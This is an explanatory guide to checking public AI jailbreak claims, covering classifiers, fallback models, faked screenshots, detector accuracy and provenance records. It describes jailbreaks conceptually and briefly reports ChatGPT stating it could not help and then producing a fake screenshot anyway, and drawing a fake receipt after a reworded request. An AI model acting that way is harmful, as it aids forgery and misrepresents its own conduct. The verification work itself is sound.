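# How to verify public jailbreak claims based on screenshots and selected outputs

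## What a public jailbreak claim asserts and what a screenshot can show

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets the model or its safeguards to let through content they should block. For example, developers try to keep their chatbots from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Often within hours of a new model's release, someone posts screenshots on social media and claims that those protections have failed.

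It sometimes matters a great deal whether a jailbreak report is accurate. In June 2026, the US government put export controls on the model Claude Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. The developer could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone until July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Officials in that case had a researchers' report to examine, while the public usually has only a few screenshots in a post.

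### How a chatbot's answer comes about

In an invented example, a company called Halyard sells a chatbot model called Corvid 4. Professional magicians have asked Halyard not to let the model give away their tricks, and Halyard has agreed, except for tricks that any beginner's book explains. A user of the app asks how a famous stage trick, the Floating Lamp, works.

That question is only part of the text that Corvid 4 processes. Before the user writes anything, the model gets instructions, called a system prompt, from Halyard or whoever built the app. The user may also have saved custom instructions, such as "be brief", which shape every answer but do not appear in the conversation. The app may add notes from earlier chats, uploaded files or search results. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns that the safeguards check all of this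 material, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

At each step of its answer, the model then computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, and the software picks one partly by chance. This process is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same question can therefore get a refusal and then a full answer a minute later, with nothing changed in between. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write the whole process as R = L(P; φ), where the system L turns a prompt P into a response R under a configuration φ, which includes the system prompt, the temperature and the other settings. A screenshot normally shows the response and part of the prompt, but none of the configuration.

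Corvid 4 may itself refuse to explain the Floating Lamp, a behavior learned in training. Separately, a safety classifier, a second AI system that checks requests and answers, may flag the exchange as off limits and block it. Some apps then use a fallback, sending the flagged question to a different, usually weaker model. Halyard's fallback is Corvid Mini.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it described the model's classifiers as "separate AI systems" covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The apps show a notice of the switch and a label with the name of the model that answered, but a cropped screenshot can leave out both.

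Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, written for programmers, uses "refusal" for a classifier's block. According to an Anthropic billing guide, the model's own refusals are different but carry the same tag in the technical record. When checking a claim, it is clearer to use "refusal" for the model's decision and "block" for the classifier's.

### Getting past the model, getting past the classifier

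To jailbreak an early chatbot, a user only had to get past the model's own refusal, which they did by wrapping a forbidden request in extra text. Developers later added classifiers that check requests, answers and the model's internal activity, so a harmful request had to get past several systems, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank.

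Talking Corvid 4 out of its refusal is different from getting the secret of the Floating Lamp past the classifier. A user can manage the first and still get nothing, because the classifier can block an answer even when the model is willing to give it. A user can also get a long and startling answer on a subject the classifier does not cover. With enough coaxing, for example, Corvid 4 might insult magicians for a page and a half, which would make a good screenshot even though the classifier played no part in it.

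Anthropic relied on this distinction when it disputed a claim about Fable 5 in June 2026. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company reserved the word "jailbreak" for getting past its core safeguards in a way that gives real help towards serious harm. *Redeploying Fable 5*, from the end of the same month, defines jailbreaks more broadly as "techniques that bypass a model's safeguards" and lists training the model to decline among the defences. Both feats are jailbreaks under that definition, but they bypass different safeguards, so anyone who claims a jailbreak should say which safeguard they bypassed.

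### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text gets prohibited answers to many different requests, even in unrelated fields, and nonuniversal if it works for only one prompt or a few. Anthropic uses finer categories because it sets its classifiers to also block some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests in that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks some specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unblocks a whole class.

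For Corvid 4, a minor jailbreak might extract a coin trick from a beginner's book, which a classifier had been blocking by mistake. A narrow one would reveal only the Floating Lamp, and a universal one would reveal the whole professional repertoire.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work testing the leading labs' models, Xander Davies says a universal jailbreak must work broadly and also get a user through a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model, with accurate information every time. He contrasts this with getting a model to say something toxic once.

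In practice, universal jailbreaks are much harder to find than narrow ones, though testers sometimes find them quickly. CNAS reports that by January 2026 testers had attacked one of Anthropic's defences for more than 1,700 hours, in 198,000 attempts, and had found only nonuniversal jailbreaks. In April the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. A claim that some jailbreak of a new model exists is therefore very likely true, but that doesn't show whether a particular post contains one.

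### The usual claim, taken apart

In August 2025, OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and said it had trained them to withstand jailbreaks. Gülen (2025) reported that within hours of the release, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced on X that the models were cracked and posted screenshots of them giving specific instructions. Ten months later, the same account posted about Fable 5 soon after its launch, again relying on several screenshots.

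Claimants often leave out the prompt they used or describe it loosely. This is reasonable, since a jailbreak is more dangerous when anyone can use it, but it means outsiders can't try the jailbreak themselves.

Three hours after Corvid 4's launch, an account called Brasskey posts: "Corvid 4 is wide open. It will tell you how any trick is done. Prompt stays private for now." Three cropped screenshots follow. The clearest shows the question about the Floating Lamp and an answer in four numbered steps. It leaves out the top of the window, the earlier messages, and whatever came below the fourth step.

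Brasskey's post is short, but a reader who accepts it accepts seven separate assertions.

| Assertion | What it means for Corvid 4 | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| The text was displayed | The app really showed Brasskey those four steps | The original conversation, from a source Brasskey cannot edit |
| The named model produced it | Corvid 4 wrote the steps, and not Corvid Mini or some other chatbot | A technical record of which model answered |
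| It came from the stated prompt and settings | Brasskey's method drew it out, with no hidden instructions doing the work | The full conversation, including system prompt, custom instructions and settings |
| It recurs at some rate | The same prompt gets the steps again | Repeated runs, with the failures counted |
| The content is accurate and should have been blocked | The steps would make a lamp float, and Halyard meant to protect them | A magician's opinion, and Halyard's written rules |
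| It gives capability gain | A reader learns something that books, search engines and weaker models would not have supplied | The same question put to those other sources |
| The method is universal | It opens the other protected tricks as well | The method tried on many tricks that somebody else has chosen |

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Corvid 4 might give the four steps every time anyone asks, but the lamp might still fall when a magician follows them. The output can also be real while people disagree about whether anything should have stopped it. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report on the Fable 5 jailbreak, called what it described "the model working as intended" in an *Atlantic* article that Willison (2026) quotes.

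A developer's denial can be divided into the same parts. If Halyard replies that Corvid 4 never wrote the steps, or that anyone could have looked them up, it should publish a record to support the first claim and a comparison with public sources to support the second.

### How far the picture reaches

A screenshot supports a claim only to the extent that the screenshot would be less likely to exist if the claim were false. Brasskey's screenshot is weak evidence even that the app displayed the text, because anyone can edit the words in a browser window before capturing it, and the result looks the same as a real screenshot. Most of the evidence that could distinguish a forgery from an honest capture, such as Brasskey's record, is outside the image.

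The four steps also don't identify the model that wrote them. If the classifier flagged the question and Corvid Mini answered it, the cropped image would look the same, and Brasskey would have posted an example of the safeguard working. The image may not show the full prompt either. The visible question may be the tenth message of a conversation, or Brasskey's custom instructions may have told the model to repeat those four steps word for word whenever the lamp is mentioned.

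The answer in a screenshot may be incomplete. A classifier can stop an answer after part of it has appeared, and Anthropic tells programmers to discard such fragments. A screenshot that ends above the break makes the interrupted answer look like a success.

A screenshot is weak evidence of how often the result recurs, because Brasskey has no particular reason to post the failures. Let p be the success rate per attempt, the share of single tries of one fixed prompt that produce the claimed result. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, a formula that Chouldechova and colleagues use to show how repeated tries inflate reported success. Suppose Brasskey runs a prompt 50 times. The chance of getting at least one good screenshot is about 64% if the prompt works 2% of the time, and practically 100% if it works 90% of the time. The reliable prompt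 is therefore only about one and a half times as likely to produce a good screenshot as the one that fails 49 times in 50. With 200 tries, the figures are 98% and 100%, and the screenshot hardly helps distinguish the two prompts.

The content of the answer can be judged more directly, because the text is there to read. If the four steps are legible and complete, a magician could say whether they would work. Whether Corvid 4 should have withheld them depends on Halyard's rules, which the image doesn't show. In its account of the Fable 5 cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic lists debugging, questions about historical vulnerabilities and even reverse engineering of malware among the uses it does not intend to block. It also puts techniques for revealing the system prompt out of scope, and publishes those prompts itself. An answer full of security jargon, or a "leaked" system prompt, can therefore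 look like a jailbreak without being one.

Showing a capability gain requires a comparison, and the screenshot contains only one side of it. As evidence of universality, Brasskey offers three tricks, which Brasskey picked after the fact. Each may have needed its own prompt, and outsiders don't know how many other tricks Brasskey tried.

### What one authentic output proves

Suppose Halyard checks its logs and confirms that Corvid 4 wrote the four steps in reply to Brasskey's prompt, under ordinary settings. We would then know that the screenshot is authentic and that the success rate per attempt is greater than zero in at least one configuration.

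This is valuable. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a kind of red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) that works as an "existence proof". It finds failures nobody had thought to look for, and it doesn't need to measure how often they occur. If Halyard had promised that Corvid 4 would never explain a protected trick, one authentic answer that did so would refute the promise, even if the next million runs were clean.

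Developers do not always promise that much. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was likely impossible, and that it aimed to make any that remained slow and costly enough to catch before people used them at scale. A single output is weak evidence against a claim about cost and scale. It does not show whether the prompt works half the time or once in ten thousand tries, or whether it would work on any trick besides the Floating Lamp. It also does not show that the steps threaten anyone's livelihood, since they may be wrong or already published in a magic primer that libraries carry.

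Frequency hardly matters when an answer does its harm the first time it appears. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows for this. It can raise the rating for a single output, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable. If the Floating Lamp were the best-kept secret in magic and the four steps were correct, one success in ten thousand attempts would be enough to ruin the trick. But no one could say this had happened until a magician had read the steps and confirmed that they work.

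## Checking that the conversation is authentic

Brasskey's most basic claim is that Halyard's app displayed those four steps for the Floating Lamp. If it didn't, there is no need to have a magician test them. A conversation is authentic if the provider (the company that runs the chatbot) sent the pictured answer in reply to the pictured messages.

### How people fake a chatbot's answer

The simplest way to fake a conversation needs no image editing. Desktop browsers include tools that let users change the text of a web page on their own screen. Brasskey could ask Corvid 4 for a pancake recipe, replace the recipe with four steps for floating a lamp, and take a screenshot. The fonts, spacing and buttons would be correct because they come from Halyard's own page. Reloading the page would restore the recipe, but people who see only the screenshot can't do that.

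In a guide for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Monitoring lists three usual ways to fake a tweet: editing the page, using a photo editor, and using a website that generates a fake post from whatever the visitor types. Similar generators exist for chatbot conversations. MakeUseOf published a real ChatGPT conversation beside a doctored one and said the edit required only five minutes and a few basic Photoshop skills.

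Some fakes consist almost entirely of real material. Cropping can remove the message where the user asked for an invented trick for a short story. Splicing joins pieces of different images, so Brasskey could place the question about the Floating Lamp above an answer about another trick. The test images in *TextShield-R1* (2026), a paper on detecting tampered text, include splices, patches copied from elsewhere in the same image, and words redrawn by an AI model.

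Image models can also draw the whole screen. In August 2026 the German newsroom CORRECTIV asked four chatbots for fake news posts carrying eight false claims, and three produced them. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused*, ChatGPT's fakes were the most convincing. In one run it drew a complete desktop with an open browser window and wrote that this made the image look more like a real screenshot. In another it wrote that it could not help, then produced the image anyway. CORRECTIV cautioned that other prompts or news brands might give different results.

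Image models' safeguards do little to stop a forger who doesn't reveal what the image is for. In TechRadar's *I tried to use ChatGPT to create fake evidence*, a reporter asked for a €508 receipt from an invented café. ChatGPT refused at first but drew it after the reporter slightly reworded the request. It refused again when the reporter asked for a new date so they could claim the meal on expenses. A picture of a chat window looks more innocent than a receipt, so a model is probably less likely to refuse to make one.

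### Why inspecting the image cannot clear it

Two groups of researchers published tests in June 2026 of how well software detects such pictures. *TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 specialised detectors and three general chatbots on 10,000 real images full of text and 10,000 fakes. Four fifths of the real images were screenshots, and the rest were photographs or scans of paper. Four image models produced the fakes, with a matching mix of topics and formats. Guessing would score 50%. The best detector, GAPL, scored 79.3%, and the best chatbot scored 77.9%.

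Most of the tools mistook fakes for real images more often than the reverse. GPT-5.4 recognised 97.4% of the real images but caught only 37.8% of the fakes, so its "fake" verdicts are much more reliable than its "real" ones. If half of all jailbreak screenshots were fakes generated by image models, Brasskey's screenshot would have about a 94% chance of being fake if GPT-5.4 classed it as fake, and still about a 39% chance if GPT-5.4 classed it as real. GAPL's errors are more evenly split between real and fake images, but a screenshot it classed as real would still have a 22% chance of being fake.

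Much of the difficulty in detecting fakes seems to come from the text, and a chatbot's answer is nearly all text. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 caught 93.3% of the fakes when OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 drew ordinary scenes without writing, but 37.8% when it drew text. They also give 37.8% as the figure for all four image models together, so the two percentages may not be directly comparable.

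Social media platforms commonly compress images again on upload, which can make fake-image detectors even less reliable. After heavier JPEG compression, GAPL's accuracy fell from 79% to 57%. Another detector, DFFreq, classified every compressed image as real, and almost every image with added random noise as fake.

*TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on about 12,000 images, including 1,000 app screenshots generated by GPT-Image-2. Four of the detectors caught between 8% and 17% of the fakes. The fifth, NPR, caught 81%, but it caught only 25% in the test by Zhang and colleagues. File compression may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues re-saved every image in one format before testing so that detectors could not identify fakes by file type. Wang and colleagues did not do this in their main test, and they found NPR highly sensitive to compression.

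Even a perfect detector of AI-generated images would miss the overwritten pancake recipe. These tools look for traces of an image model, and Brasskey's screenshot would contain none because a browser rendered all the text on a real page. Cropping leaves no such traces either, so a detector can correctly report "no sign of AI generation" for many false screenshots.

Asking a chatbot whether a picture is genuine is not a reliable check. The fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots about AI-made images of the Earth, and two Gemini models kept giving incorrect information after Full Fact had published its debunk.

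Inspecting a screenshot can expose a careless forgery. Mismatched fonts, a misplaced button or a model name the provider has never used are good reasons for doubt, but not quite proof, because apps change their layout and companies test new designs on some users.

### Three disputed pictures

In May 2024, Google began putting AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results in the US. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of absurd advice. In a blog post on May 30, Google said that a very large number of the screenshots were fake, and that the Overviews they showed on leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression had never appeared. Google also admitted that other strange answers were real, including one that treated a satirical article about eating rocks as fact.

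A fake Google AI Overview got into The New York Times. *Google's A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) carries a correction dated May 24, which withdraws a reference to an Overview that supposedly told a depressed user to jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. Quartz presented the same answer as real in an article that also quoted Google's denial.

The only source for the correction is a Google spokeswoman. Google published no records and advised readers to run the searches themselves. This check was of limited use because Google had meanwhile made more than a dozen changes to the system. A reader who searched for a shocking answer and didn't find it could not tell whether someone had faked it or Google had since fixed the problem. The New York Times' *Google Rolls Back A.I. Search Feature After Flubs and Flaws* (2024) reports that only one of the six searches Google's chief executive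 had used to demonstrate the feature still produced an Overview.

In the second case, a viral post on X claimed that Anthropic had banned a Claude user, and showed a message saying the company had also reported the user to the authorities. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic: Viral Claude "Banned and reported to authorities" message isn't real* reports that Anthropic said the message was not real. Bans themselves are common. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* counts about 52,000 appeals against them in the second half of 2025, of which about 1,700 succeeded. A reader could compare the message's wording with notices other people received. In *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file*, a developer reproduces the error he says he received, which reads only "This organization has been disabled." The viral message looks odd by comparison, but one developer's error message can't rule out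 that Anthropic uses others.

On June 18, 2024, an account on X posted what looked like an error message from a Russian-run bot whose credit for using GPT-4o had run out. The message included an instruction in Russian to argue in support of Donald Trump. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) concludes that someone had written the message by hand. It was supposed to be JSON, a strict format programs use to exchange data, but it broke the format's rules and misnamed the model. Any programmer could have checked both points without access to OpenAI's records.

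The message that seemed to expose the account as a bot was forged, though the account was a bot in a sense. OpenAI found that it had used the company's models to write earlier replies, mostly to start arguments, on subjects from motorcycles to whether the earth is flat. The account probably operated from the United States.

The original post drew five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes. Posts about it spread at least a thousand times further and prompted questions from the press. OpenAI placed the hoax near the top of Category 3 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads. Mainstream media coverage would have moved it to Category 4.

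Fakes can also be used to deny something true. In spring 2026, after Anthropic accidentally released some of the source code for its programming tool Claude Code, an image resembling a company blog page circulated on X as evidence that the leak was an April Fools' joke. Lead Stories could not find the source of the image, whose text broke off mid-sentence, and Anthropic confirmed when asked that the leak was real (*Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code*, 2026).

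### Records that are better than a screenshot

The table ranks eight kinds of record from weakest to strongest as evidence that a conversation took place. The order is approximate, since a carefully arranged recording can be stronger evidence than a careless witness's account.

| Record | How someone could mislead with it | What it leaves out | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Edit the page, splice images or have a model draw one | Whatever lies outside the crop | Small, as the claimant picks what to show |
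| Account export | Change words in the downloaded file | Often the settings behind each answer | Large, as it usually covers every conversation |
| Screen recording | Film an altered page or an imitation of the app | Anything that happened before or off screen | Account name, other chat titles, notifications |
| API log with request identifier | Attach a real identifier to invented text | Other requests, including failed tries | The full prompt, and sometimes a secret access key |
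| Share link | Get the model to repeat a prepared text | Custom instructions, discarded answers | Anyone with the link can read the conversation |
| Second person watching | Rig the computer that the observer sees | Everything before the session | The observer learns the method |
| Provider confirmation | Deny a real answer, or confirm only part of the story | The logs, which outsiders rarely see | Staff read the user's conversation |
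| Cryptographic session proof | Collude with the notary, or present an old proof as new | Hidden passages and sessions the claimant holds back | Small, as the claimant can hide passages |

A share link opens a copy of the conversation on Halyard's website, where Brasskey can't edit Corvid 4's replies. The link is therefore better evidence than an export, which is a file on Brasskey's computer that Brasskey could edit. The person checking should open the link on a different device and make sure the address belongs to Halyard.

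The link can still mislead. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, point out that chatbot apps let users edit earlier questions, delete messages and ask for a new answer, so a conversation can split into branches with no single true history. Brasskey might share the one branch in which Corvid 4 explained the lamp and leave out thirty refusals. Xing and colleagues add that the page behind a link can change after someone shares it. It is wise to save a copy at once, and to keep it private if the answer might be dangerous.

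Programmers reach a model through an API, an interface that lets other software use it. Their programs typically send the whole conversation with each request, so an unaltered log can include the system prompt and settings that a chat window hides. The provider's server also gives each request an identifier. The identifier proves nothing until Halyard looks it up, and Halyard should then check that the text also matches its records.

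An observer helps most when the claimant can't prepare for what the observer will do. For example, the observer might dictate a nonsense phrase for Brasskey to include in the next message, then open the same conversation on another computer. The phrase shows that the exchange is happening now, and the second computer guards against a doctored browser.

If Halyard confirms that the conversation is authentic, that settles the question, because the admission is against its interest. A denial is weaker evidence. Xing and colleagues note that providers alone control how they store and present conversation histories, so the other side can't check them. Courts already face this problem. In *United States v. Rinderknecht*, an affidavit used the defendant's questions to ChatGPT as evidence of intent, and in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs submitted whole conversations. According to Xing and colleagues,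 authenticating such records still depends on seized devices, later admissions and the assumption that nobody has altered the provider's logs.

One proposed remedy is for the user and the provider to both sign a running digital fingerprint of the conversation, including its branches and deletions. In a prototype, this increased the storage needed for 21 kilobytes of text by 0.9%. It would only help with conversations on services that had adopted it.

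*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) offers another way to check a provider's denial that its model produced an output. At each step, a model computes a long list of probabilities for the next piece of text, and all of one model's lists lie on a particular high-dimensional ellipse. A third party who knows the secret ellipse can test whether a disputed list lies on it, while a forger would struggle to work out its shape. The test can't be applied to a screenshot alone, because a screenshot shows only the text and not the probabilities.

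### Cryptographic proof of a web session

Brasskey's encrypted traffic with Halyard can't prove to a journalist what Halyard sent. The connection uses TLS, the encryption behind "https", which attaches a checksum to each message to reveal tampering on the way. But the browser and the server share the same secret keys. As TLSNotary's *FAQ* explains, a user who holds the key can alter the answer afterwards and compute a new checksum to match. The checksum assures Brasskey that Halyard sent the text, but a journalist can't rule out that Brasskey produced the checksum itself.

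TLSNotary, a protocol from a research lab at the Ethereum Foundation, adds a notary without whom the user cannot run the session. TLSNotary's *Introduction* describes the procedure, which for Corvid 4 would go like this:

1. Brasskey's computer and the notary jointly open a connection to Halyard's server. They use multi-party computation, a technique that lets two parties calculate something together without showing each other their secrets. To Halyard it looks like an ordinary connection.
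2. Brasskey sends the question and receives the answer. The notary can see the time of the session and the length of the messages, but not the text or the name of the server.
3. Brasskey's computer produces commitments, coded values that hide the conversation but would no longer match if anyone changed a character of it. The notary signs them, together with a commitment to the server's identity.
4. Brasskey shows a journalist the signed record and hides any passages that should stay private, such as a password.
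5. The journalist's software checks the notary's signature, compares the visible text with the commitments, and uses the server's certificate to confirm that the text came from Halyard's domain.

The journalist can also take the notary's place in the session, as *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) describes. Otherwise the journalist has to trust that Brasskey and the notary did not collude. TLSNotary (2023) suggests asking for signatures from several notaries, because the proof then holds as long as one of them is honest.

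Notarising conversations already works with commercial models. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) measured the delay for short messages to several models. Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds to answer directly and about 2.5 seconds with a notary. By the 32nd message of a conversation, the notarised answer took 6.6 seconds because each request repeats all the earlier messages. The public notary they tested accepted only 4 kilobytes of outgoing data per session, or roughly 700 words of English, which is too little for many jailbreak prompts. Their own notary accepted 64 kilobytes.

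A valid proof identifies the server that sent the output, but that server may belong to a middleman. Grigor and colleagues reached GPT-4o through a company called RedPill, so their proofs for that model show what RedPill's server sent but not which model wrote it. If Halyard's server adds Brasskey's custom instructions after the message arrives, they never appear in the session. Grigor and colleagues also warn that someone can present an old proof as new or reveal only the outputs that suit them. For example, Brasskey could notarise 200 attempts and publish only the one that worked.

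The software is also not quite finished. TLSNotary supports only version 1.2 of TLS, although 1.3 has been the current version since 2018. PSE, the lab that develops it, has paused work on TLS 1.3 support and scheduled a production-ready release for the second half of 2026. For now, a journalist can use such a proof if someone offers one, but can't reasonably require it.

### The order of checks

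It makes sense to start with checks that need nobody's cooperation. The first is to find the original post, which may be much less prominent than the copies, as OpenAI's case shows. The author may admit in the replies that it was a joke, or the original may include more images that supply the missing context. Sardarizadeh recommends searching the account's posts by date, then looking in web archives in case the author has deleted something.

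The image should be the largest and earliest copy available, because later copies have often lost detail to compression and may be cropped. If an early copy of Brasskey's screenshot includes the top of the window, it may show the label with the model's name.

The next step is to search for earlier debunks. A reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture on the web, can turn up a fact-check or show that the "new" jailbreak first circulated a year ago with a different model's name attached. Official accounts can share fakes too. Sardarizadeh recounts how the Russian embassy in London shared a fake tweet attributed to an adviser to Japan's prime minister. The adviser then confirmed that he had never posted it. In the first hours after a model's release, finding no debunk means very little because nobody has had time to write one.

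If the screenshot passes these checks, the next step is to ask Brasskey for a stronger record, starting with a share link. Brasskey may object that a link would publish the jailbreak, so the request can offer alternatives, such as sending the link privately to one person both sides trust, or opening the conversation during a video call and letting that person choose the next message. Meanwhile, the person checking can send Halyard the time of the exchange and, if Brasskey agrees, the request identifier. Halyard should then say whether it found the conversation and whether the text matches, since failing to reproduce the jailbreak doesn't establish whether the conversation took place.

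## Establishing which model answered and under what instructions

Suppose Brasskey produces a share link confirming that Halyard's app displayed the four steps for the Floating Lamp. Brasskey's post also implied that Corvid 4 wrote the steps and that a plain question was enough to get them. Either claim could still be wrong, because Corvid Mini may have answered, or the answer may have depended mostly on text outside the screenshot.

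### How the wrong model gets the credit

The name in a chat window belongs to a product, and one product can contain several models. The most obvious way for a single answer to mix them is fallback, where a second model takes over partway through. Anthropic's documentation describes what a programmer sees when a classifier blocks an answer that is already being streamed. The text already sent stays in place, the fallback model continues from there, and the opening line of the record still names the model the programmer requested. If Halyard's system worked this way, Corvid 4 could write steps one and two and Corvid Mini steps three and four, all under the name Corvid 4.

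After a fallback, Anthropic's system can send later messages in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those answers have no handover marker, because no classifier blocked anything on those turns. The full technical record still shows which model wrote them, but someone who searches only for the marker will miss them.

The same question can also get different results in an app and through an API. At launch, Fable 5's fallback was automatic only in Anthropic's own apps. A program using the API got a block instead of an answer unless its author had switched fallback on, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. *Fallbacks*, a UK AI Security Institute guide to its testing software Inspect, says Inspect ignores the fallback setting when Claude runs on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.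 Some apps also pick a model for each message without asking the user, for instance a cheap one for easy questions.

The system behind a model name can change without the name changing. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. As with Google's AI Overviews, a failed attempt in July was almost no evidence about whether the technique had worked in June. Different names can also refer to the same underlying model with different safeguards, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A trusted partner with access to Mythos 5 could therefore get an answer from that model without bypassing any of Fable 5's classifiers.

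Even when the claimed model did answer, its answer may have been weakened. Data Science Dojo reported that at launch Fable 5 could give weakened answers about training large AI models without telling the user, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic's current documentation describes a visible block for such requests instead.

A model's name is least informative for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Someone could retrain a copy of gpt-oss-120b until it stopped refusing, keep the name, and post its answers as a jailbreak. Those answers would be evidence only about the altered copy, not about the model OpenAI released.

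### What happened to Fable 5's test scores

Even professional testers with full access to their own logs had trouble telling which model had answered. Claude Code recorded the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which tasks Fable 5 had done itself.

The table shows how often this happened. Most of the figures come from the DeepLearning.AI article. The last row comes from a small test on the website seconds0, whose author describes the test as a measurement of one configuration.

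| Test | Share blocked or passed to Opus 4.8 | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a set of ten tests | About 8% | 64.9 with Opus 4.8's answers included |
| Humanity's Last Exam, difficult academic questions | 9% | 53%, a record at the time |
| Agents' Last Exam, long practical tasks | About 35% | 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did alone, 17.6% on diverted tasks |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | At least 37%, judging by the scores | 93.18% with fallback, 55.56% with blocks counted as failures |
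| ProgramBench | 100% | Not given |
| 120 harmless exam questions | 36% | Opus 4.8 answered all 120 |

The GPQA figures come from the testing company Vals AI, which had switched fallback on because the API blocked so many biology and cybersecurity questions (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Without Opus 4.8's answers, Fable 5's score fell by about 38 points, so Opus 4.8 must have answered more than a third of the questions correctly. Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. Its score on Vals AI's overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

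Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions is consistent with this because the blocks cluster by subject. In the small test, Fable 5's classifiers blocked all 15 high-school biology questions and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none in mathematics or philosophy. Fallback is therefore rare overall but common in the subjects that people most want jailbreaks for. If a screenshot shows "Fable 5" answering a biology question, Opus 4.8 is much more likely to have written the answer than the 5% figure would suggest. The same doubt applied to the Fable 5 screenshots of June 2026.

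The problem also affected a later model. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that fallback models helped with 23 of 267 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Counting those 23 as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%, a difference of 16 tasks, so 16 of the 23 must have been passed with a fallback model's help. In LatchBio's biology tests, Fable 5.1 refused every long task.

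Either way of scoring is reasonable, but one measures what a customer receives and the other measures what Fable 5 can do with its safeguards in place. A tester who ignores the blocks can't tell whether a safeguard stopped a task or the model failed it, because a blocked task typically scores zero, just as a failed one does, according to Inspect's documentation. The same distinction applies to Brasskey's post. If Corvid Mini gave away the Floating Lamp, Halyard's product may still have let out something it shouldn't have, but the claim "Corvid 4 is wide open" would be false.

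### Records that name the model

The best evidence is the record the provider's server attaches to each answer. Anthropic's API returns the name of the model that produced the message, a marker wherever one model took over from another, and a list of every attempt. If the answer was streamed, the person checking needs both the beginning and the end of this record. In an app, the equivalents are the label on the answer and the notice that the model switched, and a fresh, uncropped capture should include both.

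A dated version name is more useful than an undated one because it should keep referring to the same model, whereas providers often switch an undated name to a newer version. The provider can still retune the classifiers around the model at any time, so the claim should also include the date and time of the conversation.

Some APIs return a code, called a system fingerprint, that typically changes when the provider replaces the model. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, held repeated 25-message conversations with GPT-4o through ten resellers. OpenAI's own API returned one code throughout, while one reseller returned four. A changed code is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that the model was replaced, since routine maintenance could probably change it too.

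All these records are only as honest as the server that sends them, which matters if Brasskey reached Corvid 4 through another company.

### Resellers and the model behind the label

Resellers, also called relays or gateways, sell access to other companies' models, often at a discount or in countries where the developer doesn't operate. A claimant may use one in good faith. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in the code of 187 research papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three of these resellers. Eleven failed a test of model identity, and another three differed substantially from the official version.

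They also ran standard jailbreak tests through the same three resellers and had an AI judge score the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. With one attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers scored 0.90 through Google's own service and about 0.67 through the resellers. With another attack on GPT-5-mini, answers scored 0.04 through one reseller and 0.02 through OpenAI, though both scores are tiny. A jailbreak can therefore look weaker or stronger through a reseller than on the real service.

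The identity test recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% at Google. Something other than a simple model swap, such as different settings or added instructions, may have caused the gap, but the experiment doesn't show what.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with questions that the real models usually get right and cheaper ones miss. Seven of the ten cheap resellers returned answers that differed detectably from the official ones, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With only 20 resellers, a gap that large could arise by chance about 7% of the time.

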